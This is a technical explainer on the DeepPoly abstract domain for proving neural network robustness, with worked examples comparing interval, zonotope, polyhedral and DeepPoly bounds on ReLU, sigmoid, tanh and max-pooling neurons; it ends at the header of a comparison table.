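# The DeepPoly abstract domain and back-substitution to the input layer

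## Proving a property for every input in a region

DeepPoly is a method for proving that a neural network has a desired property for every input in a region. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the method and a program of the same name in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). A neural network computes its output through a long series of intermediate numbers. DeepPoly calculates limits on each of these numbers that hold for every input in the region. If the limits on the outputs are tight enough, they prove the property. The method is a form of abstract interpretation, a framework that Cousot and Cousot set out in 1977 for proving facts about computer programs.

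### The robustness question

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, partly because it makes sense for almost any classifier. A classifier is a network with one output per class, and its answer is the class whose output is largest. Such networks sometimes change their answer when an image gets slightly darker or a single pixel changes. A classifier is robust on a set of inputs if it gives the same answer for all of them.

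Take an image of a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Let every pixel move up or down by at most 0.1, say. Each pixel then has an interval of possible values in place of a single value, and the input region X is the set of all images that stay inside the intervals:

X = [l1, u1] × [l2, u2] × … × [l784, u784]

N(x)_j is the network's output for class j on input x, and k is the class "7". The network classifies the whole region correctly if N(x)_k > N(x)_j for every x in X and every class j other than k. Any x in X that breaks one of these inequalities is a counterexample.

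Properties unrelated to images can take the same form, in which the inputs range over intervals and the claim concerns the outputs. Albarghouthi describes a network, first studied by Katz and colleagues, that advises an aircraft on how to avoid an intruder and picks the action with the lowest score. One requirement is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500 whenever the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft is fast.

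Running the network on every image in the region is infeasible. Singh and colleagues note that even two possible values per pixel would give 2^784 images, a 237-digit number. Testing all of these images would still not prove the property, because a network can satisfy it at both ends of an interval and violate it in between. For example, a network that computes the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) outputs 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, but 0 at x = 0.

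Researchers also search for counterexamples directly, typically by following the network's gradients. Finding one shows that the network is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. Exact methods can settle the question, but Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks built on the function max(0, v) (cited in Tsao, 2024, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*), so no known exact method has a manageable running time in the worst case. Albarghouthi estimated in 2021 that one large family of exact methods could handle networks with up to around a hundred thousand such functions, which was small compared with the leading networks of the time. Abstract interpretation is faster than exact methods but less precise.

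### A network as a list of assignments

The analysis goes through the network one step at a time, so it helps to write the network as a program without loops. A unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer plus a constant (the affine step), then applies a nonlinear function to the result (the activation step). The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the max(0, v) above. It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

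DeepPoly gives each of these steps its own variable. From here on, "neuron" means one such variable, so a unit with an affine step and a ReLU counts as two neurons. Singh and colleagues need four kinds of assignment:

- affine assignments;
- ReLU assignments;
- assignments for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions;
- max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values.

Convolutional layers are affine, so they need no separate type of assignment. Each variable is assigned only once, and its assignment uses only earlier variables.

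Singh and colleagues explain their method on a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, then two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs:

| Step | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, affine step | x3 ← x1 + x2 | x4 ← x1 − x2 |
| First hidden layer, ReLU | x5 ← max(0, x3) | x6 ← max(0, x4) |
| Second hidden layer, affine step | x7 ← x5 + x6 | x8 ← x5 − x6 |
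| Second hidden layer, ReLU | x9 ← max(0, x7) | x10 ← max(0, x8) |
| Output layer, affine step only | x11 ← x9 + x10 + 1 | x12 ← x10 |

The inputs represent a two-pixel image, where each pixel can take any value in [−1, 1]. The outputs x11 and x12 are the scores of the two classes, and the goal is to prove that x11 > x12 for every input in the region. On the input (1, 1), the network computes x3 = 2 and x4 = 0, then x5 = 2 and x6 = 0, then 2 for each of x7, x8, x9 and x10, and then x11 = 5 and x12 = 2. The property holds for this input, but the region contains infinitely many others.

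A person can prove by hand that the claim holds for every input. Since x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10, the difference x11 − x12 equals x9 + 1. This is at least 1 because x9 is the output of a ReLU and so is never negative. The goal is a mechanical procedure that finds such a proof even when the network has thousands of neurons and weights like 0.031.

### Abstract interpretation

One way to prove the property would be to compute the set of all outputs the network produces for inputs in the region and check that every output satisfies x11 > x12. But a computer cannot handle arbitrary infinite sets, so abstract interpretation works only with sets that have a short description.

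A description is a finite piece of data, such as the pair of numbers in [0, 10]. An abstract domain is the set of all descriptions an analysis may use. The concretization of a description, written γ, is the set of values it stands for, which for [0, 10] is all real numbers from 0 to 10.

To get from one step of the network to the next, the analysis also needs an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a description of the values before an assignment and returns a description of the values after it. For the assignment y ← x + 1, the obvious transformer turns [0, 10] into [1, 11]. A transformer is sound if the concretization of its result contains every value the assignment can produce, even if it contains others too. Returning [1, 12] would be sound but imprecise, whereas returning [1, 10.5] would be unsound because it leaves out the values between 10.5 and 11. A chain of sound transformers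 is sound, so a designer can check the transformer for each kind of assignment separately and then apply them to networks of any size.

A sound analysis cannot prove a false claim. Suppose x11 ≤ x12 for some input in the region. By soundness, the final concretization contains the values that the network computes on this input. The analysis reports a proof only if x11 > x12 holds throughout the concretization, so it reports no proof in this case.

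The analysis can, however, fail to prove a true claim. The final concretization may contain combinations of values that no input produces, and if x11 ≤ x12 in one of them, the proof fails even though the property holds. A failed proof therefore leaves the property undecided. Urban (2020), in *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, labels the two outcomes "stable" and "alarm", and an alarm may be false. Tsao calls an analysis complete if it can prove every true claim. Abstract interpretation of neural networks is in general incomplete.

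The choice of abstract domain affects how closely the descriptions follow the values that occur, and therefore how often the proof fails on a robust network.

### Intervals, and why they fail on the example

The simplest domain records only an interval for each neuron. For an affine step, the new lower bound uses the lower bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of variables with negative coefficients, and the new upper bound uses the opposite ones. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

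On the running example, these rules first give x3 and x4 the interval [−2, 2], since the sum and difference of two numbers in [−1, 1] lie between −2 and 2. The ReLUs cut this to [0, 2] for x5 and x6. Adding these two intervals gives x7 in [0, 4], and subtracting them gives x8 in [0 − 2, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2]. The next ReLUs leave x9 in [0, 4] and x10 in [0, 2]. Then x11 lies in [0 + 0 + 1, 4 + 2 + 1] = [1, 7], and x12 in [0, 2]. The table lists these intervals beside the exact ranges, which are easy to work out for a network this small.

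| Neuron or expression | Interval analysis | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [1, 3] |

In the last row, the smallest value of x11 − x12 compatible with the intervals is 1 − 2 = −1, so the analysis cannot rule out x12 > x11 and the proof fails.

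No input gives a difference near −1. A difference of −1 would require x11 = 1 and x12 = 2 at the same time, but x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 can equal 1 only if x10 = 0, while x12 = 2 means x10 = 2. The two separate intervals do not capture that both outputs depend on x10. Even the exact ranges, [1, 5] and [0, 2], give a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the difference, so the proof needs a relation between the two outputs.

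The same loss happens earlier in the network, at x7. Reaching its upper bound of 4 would require x5 and x6 to both equal 2, so x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2. Adding these equations gives x1 = 2, which lies outside the region. The true maximum of x7 is 2. If x3 and x4 are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. Otherwise at most one of the two ReLUs is nonzero, and its output is at most 2.

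Albarghouthi illustrates the problem with a minimal network that computes −x from x and then adds the two. The result is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval analysis returns [−1, 1]. Each step gives the tightest possible bounds for inputs that vary independently, so the error comes entirely from treating x and −x as independent.

### Polyhedra and zonotopes

Program analysis has long used domains that keep relations between variables. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978) used convex polyhedra in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, and *Applications of Polyhedral Computations* traces all use of polyhedra in program analysis back to them. A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Since one inequality can involve several variables, the list can express x12 = x10 as two inequalities. With that relation available, the running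 example poses no difficulty.

Analysis with polyhedra requires a lot of computation. Finding the largest or smallest value of one variable means solving a linear program (optimizing a linear expression under linear constraints). The number of constraints can also grow exponentially as the analysis proceeds, so Singh and colleagues consider the full domain infeasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

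Zonotopes need less computation. *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, by Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, presents an implementation for program analysis, and Albarghouthi credits Gehr and colleagues with the first use on neural networks, in 2018. A zonotope analysis writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols ε1, ε2, …, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Different neurons can share symbols, which lets the domain keep relations between them. Affine steps lose no precision, so in the running example, where x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, the analysis gives x3 = ε1 + ε2 and x4 = ε1 − ε2, and x3 + x4 is exactly 2·ε1.

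Tsao gives a small case where this helps. The inputs are x1 in [1, 2] and x2 in [2, 3], the hidden units compute a1 = max(0, 0.8·x1 − 0.7·x2) and a2 = max(0, 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2), and the output is −a1 + 0.4·a2. The goal is to prove that the output is at least 0.5, and its true minimum is 0.64. Intervals give a lower bound of only 0.44, so the proof fails. This bound combines the largest a1, which needs x1 = 2, with the smallest a2, which needs x1 = 1. Zonotopes give a lower bound just above 0.54, which is enough to prove the property.

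Zonotopes lose precision at a ReLU whose input can have either sign. No affine form matches the bend at zero, so the usual rule encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the gap. For x5 = max(0, x3) with x3 in [−2, 2], the lines are 0.5·x3 and 0.5·x3 + 1. At x3 = −2 the lower line allows x5 = −1, which no ReLU can output.

Applying this rule to the running example gives x7 = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which ranges over [−1, 3], although x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative. Because this range includes negative values, the analysis has to approximate the next ReLU, whose lower line, 0.75·x7, allows x9 to fall to −0.75. The x10 terms cancel in x11 − x12, leaving x9 + 1, which is at least 0.25. So zonotopes prove the claim, but with a quarter of the true margin of 1.

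On a deeper network, such losses can add up until the proof fails, and Singh and colleagues report that their earlier zonotope-based verifier loses significant precision when the input intervals get wider. DeepPoly instead uses the linear inequalities of polyhedra but allows only two per neuron, which limits the computation and still recovers the full margin of 1 on this network.

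## The abstract element: two linear constraints and an interval per neuron

An abstract element is DeepPoly's description of all the neurons that the analysis has processed so far. For each neuron x_i it contains a lower expression L_i, an upper expression U_i and two numbers, l_i and u_i. The neuron's value lies between the two expressions (its symbolic bounds) and also between the two numbers (its concrete bounds). Each expression is a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier neurons:

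L_i(x) = v + Σ w_j·x_j, where the sum runs over j = 1, …, i − 1

U_i has the same form, with its own constant and weights. Singh and colleagues define an abstract element over n neurons as the tuple ⟨L, U, l, u⟩, where each entry is a list of length n, though they write a≤ and a≥ instead of L and U. Constants and concrete bounds may also be −∞ or +∞, meaning there is no bound, but this doesn't happen in a network whose inputs range over finite intervals.

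In the running example, the element looks like this once the analysis has processed x8:

| Neuron | Lower expression | Upper expression | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x2 | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |

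The inputs have constant bounds. An affine neuron has the same expression as its lower and upper bound, because it equals that expression exactly. Apart from the inputs, only the ReLU neurons x5 and x6 have symbolic bounds that differ.

The concretization is the set of all value assignments that satisfy the symbolic bounds:

γ(a) = { x ∈ ℝⁿ : L_i(x) ≤ x_i ≤ U_i(x) for every i = 1, …, n }

A member of γ(a) is a list of n numbers, one for each neuron. For example, the network computes 0 for every neuron from x3 to x8 on the input (0, 0), and this list belongs to γ(a). The list with x1 to x4 equal to 0, x5 = 1, x6 = 0.5, x7 = 1.5 and x8 = 0.5 also belongs to γ(a), although no input produces it. It satisfies the bounds because U_5 and U_6 both equal 1 when x3 and x4 are 0.

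The formula does not include the numbers l_i and u_i. They would be redundant because DeepPoly maintains a domain invariant that the symbolic bounds must imply the concrete ones. The later paper *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) does include them, requiring every member of γ(a) to satisfy both the symbolic bounds and the intervals. The two definitions give the same set as long as the invariant holds. They can differ when a program takes some intervals from another, tighter calculation.

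### Why expressions use only earlier neurons

DeepPoly prevents circular constraints by ordering the neurons and letting each neuron's bounds mention only earlier ones. For example, x5 and x6 both lie in [0, 2], so x5 ≤ x6 + 2 and x6 ≤ x5 + 2. If an analysis stored both as upper bounds, substituting one into the other to find the largest value of x5 would give x5 ≤ x5 + 4, then x5 ≤ x5 + 8, and so on, without ever producing a number. DeepPoly therefore permits the bound x6 ≤ x5 + 2 but not x5 ≤ x6 + 2.

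This rule guarantees that substitution terminates. Replacing the neuron with the largest index in an expression by one of its symbolic bounds introduces only neurons with smaller indices, so the largest index drops by at least one each time. An expression for x_i therefore becomes a constant after at most i − 1 replacements. Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that their rule for affine neurons terminates.

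Because of this order, the analysis also never has to revise an earlier neuron. For every combination of earlier values in γ, a sound transformer allows x_i to take the value that the assignment produces. Adding x_i to the element therefore removes none of those combinations, and the intervals already computed for x1 to x_(i−1) do not change.

Ordinary programs don't have such an order. In a loop, the assignment x ← x + 1 makes a variable depend on its own previous value, whereas a network assigns each variable once. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that classical domains suit neural networks badly because networks typically have no loops but very many nonlinear assignments.

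### Why there is only one constraint on each side

A ReLU is unstable if its input may be negative or positive. In the running example x5 = max(0, x3) is unstable, because x3 ranges over [−2, 2]. The tightest convex shape around the function on this interval needs three inequalities, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note for ReLU in general:

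- x5 ≥ 0
- x5 ≥ x3
- x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1

Two of the three are lower bounds, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them.

To see what would happen if it kept both, take the next affine neuron, x7 = x5 + x6. With two lower bounds for x5 and two for x6, there are four ways to combine them into a lower bound for x7: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. In terms of the inputs these are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of the four is redundant, because each is the largest at some input:

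| Input (x1, x2) | 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2·x1 | True value of x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Together, the four lower bounds on x7 are exact. DeepPoly derives a single lower bound, x7 ≥ 0, which is 2 too low at the input (1, 0).

If every neuron has two lower bounds and one upper bound, the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially. To bound a weighted sum from below, the analysis replaces each neuron with a positive weight by a lower bound, and each neuron with a negative weight by an upper bound. A sum with p positive and n negative weights therefore has 2^p possible lower bounds and, similarly, 2^n possible upper bounds. For a layer of 100 unstable neurons with half the weights positive, that is 2^50, or about 10^15, of each. Substituting further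 back can double the number again for every unstable neuron the analysis reaches.

The substitution causes the blow-up. Storing three inequalities for every unstable ReLU takes little space, and a program can pass the whole system to a linear-programming solver without eliminating variables first. But the solver is slow. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja et al., 2020) compared it with DeepPoly on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, excluding those the network misclassified. On the paper's smallest fully connected network, the solver proved robustness for 201 images and took 50.5 seconds per image, while the paper's implementation of DeepPoly proved it for 160 and took 0.7 seconds per image.

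Some of this precision can be recovered without adding constraints, because DeepPoly's format allows the bound on a ReLU to mention neurons other than the ReLU's own input. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive upper bounds that refer directly to the neurons one step further back. On the running example, these include x5 ≤ x2 + 1 and x6 ≤ 1 − x2. The first holds because x5 is either 0 or x1 + x2, and neither exceeds x2 + 1 when the inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The same argument works for x6. Adding the two bounds gives x7 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, whereas DeepPoly's usual bounds give x7 ≤ 3.

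One neuron can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the hard part is choosing a good one. A variant of DeepPoly that selects them during the analysis verified 279 images on the network above, at 8.7 seconds per image. It outperformed the solver that used all three inequalities, while still using a single upper bound per neuron.

### The connection with Fourier–Motzkin elimination

Fourier–Motzkin elimination is a general procedure for removing a variable from a system of linear inequalities. To remove y, the procedure solves each inequality that contains y for y, which gives either a lower or an upper bound. A suitable value of y exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. The procedure therefore replaces p lower bounds and q upper bounds on y with p × q inequalities without y.

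These products grow quickly. Ten lower and ten upper bounds leave 100 inequalities. If those split evenly for the next variable, they leave 2,500, and another even split leaves 1,562,500. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the procedure is notoriously inefficient in practice, but very efficient for verifying networks when each ReLU has one lower and one upper inequality.

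The running example shows why. Suppose the analysis wants an upper bound on x7 and starts from x7 ≤ x5 + x6. To eliminate x6, it needs the inequalities that contain x6:

- x7 − x5 ≤ x6, from the starting inequality
- 0 ≤ x6, from L_6
- x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, from U_6

The lower and upper constraints on x6 combine into one inequality, 0 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, which adds nothing because x4 is always at least −2. Combining the starting inequality with U_6 gives x7 ≤ x5 + 0.5·x4 + 1. Eliminating x6 therefore replaces the starting inequality with just one useful inequality, and the same happens when the analysis eliminates x5.

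The result is the starting inequality with x6 replaced by its upper expression. Back-substitution makes this replacement directly, without writing down the useless inequality. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues explain that the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which of its two bounds to use. To find an upper bound, back-substitution replaces a neuron with its upper expression if its coefficient is positive and with its lower expression if its coefficient is negative.

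The index order is essential here too. In a full network, x6 also appears in the constraints of x8, so eliminating x6 first would require combining all the constraints that contain it. The analysis works backwards from the latest neuron, so when it reaches x6, that variable appears only in its own two constraints and in the expression being bounded.

### Comparison with polyhedra, intervals and zonotopes

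A general polyhedron can have any number of constraints, while a DeepPoly element over n neurons has 2n, or 24 for the twelve neurons of the running example. This limit on the number of constraints matters more than their required form, because any linear inequality can be solved for its latest variable to give a bound of that form. For instance, x7 = x5 + x6 never exceeds 2, so DeepPoly could store the bound x6 ≤ 2 − x5. But x6 can have only one upper bound, so this would replace x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1, whereas a polyhedron can contain both.

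In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) accordingly call DeepPoly a sub-polyhedral domain and describe it as more precise than octagons on neural networks. Octagons are another restricted form of polyhedra. Their inequalities involve at most two variables, with coefficients of 1 or −1, so they cannot express x7 = x5 + x6.

Intervals are the special case in which every expression is a constant, with L_i = l_i and U_i = u_i. DeepPoly can therefore describe every box, but this does not guarantee that its analysis finds intervals as tight as plain interval analysis does.

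The comparison with zonotopes is easiest to see in a drawing of a single ReLU. Put x3 on the horizontal axis, from −2 to 2, and x5 on the vertical axis. The function runs flat along the axis from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (2, 2). Each domain encloses this bent line in a different shape:

| Relaxation | Lower edge | Upper edge | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest convex shape | 0, then x3 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | (−2, 0), (0, 0), (2, 2) |
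| DeepPoly, flat lower bound | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | (−2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) |
| DeepPoly, sloped lower bound | x3 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | (−2, −2), (−2, 0), (2, 2) |
| Zonotope | 0.5·x3 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | (−2, −1), (−2, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1) |

Both DeepPoly shapes are triangles, and no zonotope is a triangle. Reversing the sign of every ε symbol reflects each point of a zonotope through its centre, so a zonotope must be symmetric about that point, and a triangle has no such symmetry. The usual zonotope rule for a ReLU therefore uses two parallel lines. DeepPoly's lines need not be parallel, and Salman and colleagues say this is why it achieves better results than the zonotope method DeepZ.

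In this drawing, the parallelogram and DeepPoly's triangles all have an area of 4, but DeepPoly's flat lower bound excludes the negative values of x5 that the parallelogram allows. When the input interval is not centered on zero, the better triangle also has a smaller area than the parallelogram. For an input in [−1, 3], the triangle's area is 2 and the parallelogram's is 3.

Zonotopes in turn include shapes that DeepPoly lacks. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs:

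x1 = 1 − 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε3
x2 = 1 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2

With every ε in [−1, 1], each input ranges over [0, 2]. The shared symbol ε1 cancels in the sum, so x1 + x2 stays between 1 and 3. The region is a hexagon, formed by cutting two opposite corners off a square. A DeepPoly element over x1 and x2 has only four constraints. It can use only one of the lower bounds 0 and 1 − x1 on x2, and only one of the upper bounds 2 and 3 − x1. Therefore, neither domain contains the other.

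This matters less for networks because the input region is usually a box. Starting from a box, a zonotope analysis approximates only the unstable ReLUs, each with one lower line and one upper line. DeepPoly could store the same constraints because they fit its format. The position of x5 between its two lines then gives the same information as the new ε symbol in a zonotope analysis. DeepPoly can even express the six-sided region if the inputs are the symbols ε1, ε2 and ε3, and x1 and x2 are affine neurons computed from them.

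### What the intervals are for

The analysis uses the concrete bounds at every activation, although they add no information to γ. For a ReLU, it first checks whether the input can change sign. The interval of x7 is [0, 3], so x9 = max(0, x7) equals x7, and the analysis records x7 as both the lower and the upper expression for x9. The interval of x8 is [−2, 2], so x10 = max(0, x8) needs a relaxation, whose slopes also depend on the two endpoints.

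Reading a neuron's two stored bounds takes constant time. Computing them takes longer because it may require substituting all the way back to the inputs. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this substitution is the main bottleneck of DeepPoly. Storing the bounds avoids repeating it when the next activation uses them.

The intervals also affect the precision of later bounds. If the analysis had found only [−4, 4] for x3 instead of [−2, 2], the upper bound on x5 would have been 0.5·x3 + 2 instead of 0.5·x3 + 1. Every later expression that used this bound would include the extra 1, multiplied by the coefficient of x5, even if the analysis found a better interval for x3 afterwards.

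## Bounding ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling

DeepPoly generally has to approximate activation functions, unlike affine neurons. For each function, its transformer takes the concrete bounds of the input and returns a lower expression, an upper expression and an interval for the output. In the rules below, x is the input neuron, with concrete bounds l and u, and y is the output neuron.

### ReLU

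Singh and colleagues distinguish three cases for y = max(0, x):

| Case | Condition | Lower expression | Upper expression | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Always active | l ≥ 0 | x | x | [l, u] |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | λ·x | u·(x − l)/(u − l) | [λ·l, u] |

Only the unstable case loses precision.

The upper line in that case connects the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), so its equation is y = u·(x − l)/(u − l). ReLU is convex, so its graph stays on or below this line between l and u. Any other valid upper line must be at least as high at both ends, and is therefore at least as high everywhere in between.

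For the lower line, any slope λ from 0 to 1 works, because λ·x is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. Slopes outside this range give looser bounds. A line steeper than 1 can be no higher than u at x = u, so it lies below y = x on the rest of the interval. A line with negative slope can be no higher than 0 at x = l, so it is negative on the rest of the interval.

Unlike the upper line, the lower line has no single slope that is best for all inputs. With λ = 1 it is exact for positive x but falls to l at the left end. With λ = 0 it is exact for negative x but stays at zero while the ReLU rises to u.

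### Choosing the lower slope by area

DeepPoly picks whichever of λ = 0 and λ = 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The average gap between two straight lines equals their gap at the midpoint of the interval. At the midpoint, the upper line has height u/2 and the lower line has height λ·(l + u)/2. Multiplying the gap by the width gives:

area = 0.5·(u − l)·(u − λ·(l + u))

The area is 0.5·u·(u − l) for λ = 0 and 0.5·(−l)·(u − l) for λ = 1. It changes linearly with λ, so it is smallest at one of these two values. The rule is therefore λ = 0 if u ≤ −l and λ = 1 otherwise. When u = −l, every λ gives the same area, and Singh and colleagues choose λ = 0.

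For an input in [−3, 1], the area between the bounds is 2 with λ = 0 and 6 with λ = 1, so DeepPoly uses λ = 0, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.25·x + 0.75 and the interval [0, 1]. For an input in [−1, 3], the areas swap, and the bounds become x ≤ y ≤ 0.75·x + 0.75 with the interval [−1, 3]. This interval includes −1, which a ReLU never outputs, because the lower bound allows it and the domain invariant requires the interval to include every value the bounds allow.

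On the running example, the rule gives:

| Neuron | Input | Case | Lower expression | Upper expression | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | x3 in [−2, 2] | unstable | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | x4 in [−2, 2] | unstable | 0 | 0.5·x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x9 | x7 in [0, 3] | always active | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | x8 in [−2, 2] | unstable | 0 | 0.5·x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |

All three unstable inputs have u = −l, so the tie rule applies to each. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at x = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l). This is 1 for x5, x6 and x10. The gap is much smaller when the interval barely crosses zero. For example, if x7 ranged over [−0.1, 3], it would be about 0.1.

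The same cases work for other functions made of two linear pieces. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) applies them to the absolute value, whose bounds are also exact when the input cannot change sign. On [−1, 3], the upper bound is the line through the ends of the graph, 0.5·x + 1.5, and any line λ·x with λ between −1 and 1 is a lower bound.

### Sigmoid and tanh

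Sigmoid is the function e^x/(e^x + 1), which rises from 0 to 1. Tanh has the same S shape but rises from −1 to 1. Both functions increase everywhere, getting steeper up to x = 0 and flatter after it. DeepPoly bounds both with the same rule, where g is either function and g′ is its derivative.

Since g increases, the output interval is [g(l), g(u)]. If l = u, both expressions are the constant g(l). Otherwise the lower line passes through the left end of the curve, (l, g(l)), and the upper line through the right end, (u, g(u)). The rule chooses each line's slope from two candidates:

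- s = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l), the slope of the chord between the two ends
- t = min(g′(l), g′(u)), the smaller of the two end-point derivatives

| Position of the interval | Slope of the lower line | Slope of the upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | s | t |
| u ≤ 0 | t | s |
| l ≤ 0 < u | t | t |

For positive inputs, the curve flattens as it rises, so it lies above its chord, and the chord can serve as the lower line. The derivative is smaller at u than at the lower endpoint, so the upper line is the tangent at u. For negative inputs, the chord is the upper line and the tangent at the lower endpoint is the lower line.

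If the interval contains zero, the chord generally crosses the curve, so it can't serve as either bound. Lines with slope t work because the curve's slope is never less than t on the interval. The lower line meets the curve at the left end and rises no faster than the curve, so it never goes above it. The upper line meets the curve at the right end and, moving left, falls no faster than the curve, so it never goes below it.

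Take sigmoid on [−1, 1]. Its end values are 0.269 and 0.731, so the chord has slope 0.231. At x = 0.5 the chord has height 0.616 and the sigmoid 0.622, so the chord is not an upper bound. At x = −0.5 the heights are 0.384 and 0.378, so it isn't a lower bound either. The derivative of sigmoid is σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)), where σ denotes sigmoid, and at both ends this is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. The bounds are therefore:

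- lower: 0.269 + 0.197·(x + 1) = 0.197·x + 0.466
- upper: 0.731 + 0.197·(x − 1) = 0.197·x + 0.534

These parallel lines are 0.069 apart, which is 15% of the distance between the interval bounds. Tanh is steeper, and its lines on [−1, 1] are 0.42·x − 0.342 and 0.42·x + 0.342. They are 0.683 apart, or 45% of the distance between its interval bounds.

The rule gives much looser bounds on wide intervals because the curve is almost flat at both ends. For sigmoid on [−5, 5], the slope t is 0.0066. The gap between the lines at x = 0 is 0.92, only slightly smaller than the 0.99 gap from plain interval bounds.

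Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced a method with better lines, Ti-Lin, in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. When the interval is centered on zero and the unperturbed input gives x = 0, Ti-Lin's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and just touches it further right. The lower line starts at the right end and just touches the curve further left. This reduces the gap between the lines at x = 0 from 0.92 to 0.27 on [−5, 5], and from 0.069 to 0.009 on [−1, 1].

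A smaller area at each neuron usually helps, but not always. Xiao and colleagues compared two earlier tools, VeriNet, which minimizes the area, and DeepCert, which does not. VeriNet proved robustness for larger perturbations in 78% of the MNIST cases. But on a six-layer sigmoid network it proved robustness only up to a change of 0.030 per pixel, compared with 0.036 for DeepCert. The area measures how loose the bounds are at one neuron but doesn't account for how later layers use it.

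### Max-pooling

If one input to a max-poolingneuron has a lower bound above the upper bounds of all the others, it must be the largest. DeepPoly then sets the output equal to that input and copies its interval. For example, if the inputs lie in [0, 2] and [3, 5], the output always equals the second input.

Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input neuron with the largest lower bound as the lower expression, since the maximum is at least as large as any input. The upper expression is a constant, the largest of the inputs' upper bounds. The output interval runs from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound.

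Let y = max(p, q), with p in [0, 2] and q in [1, 3]. Either input can be the larger. Since q has the larger lower bound, the bounds are q ≤ y ≤ 3, and the interval for y is [1, 3].

The constant upper bound 3 discards the relation between the output and its inputs. Suppose a later neuron computes y − q, which has a true maximum of 1, reached at p = 2 and q = 1. With the constant bound, the analysis gets y − q ≤ 3 − q ≤ 2, the same bound the intervals alone would give. With the lower expression, the analysis proves that y − q is at least 0, while the intervals allow −2.

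Replacing the constant with a sloped plane recovers the lost precision. Ti-Lin looks for the valid plane that encloses the least volume, which here gives y ≤ 0.5·p + q. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxLin, which also keeps the highest point of the plane low and gives y ≤ 0.5·q + 1.5. The table compares the bounds at the region's four corners and center.

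| p | q | True maximum | DeepPoly: 3 | Ti-Lin: 0.5·p + q | MaxLin: 0.5·q + 1.5 |
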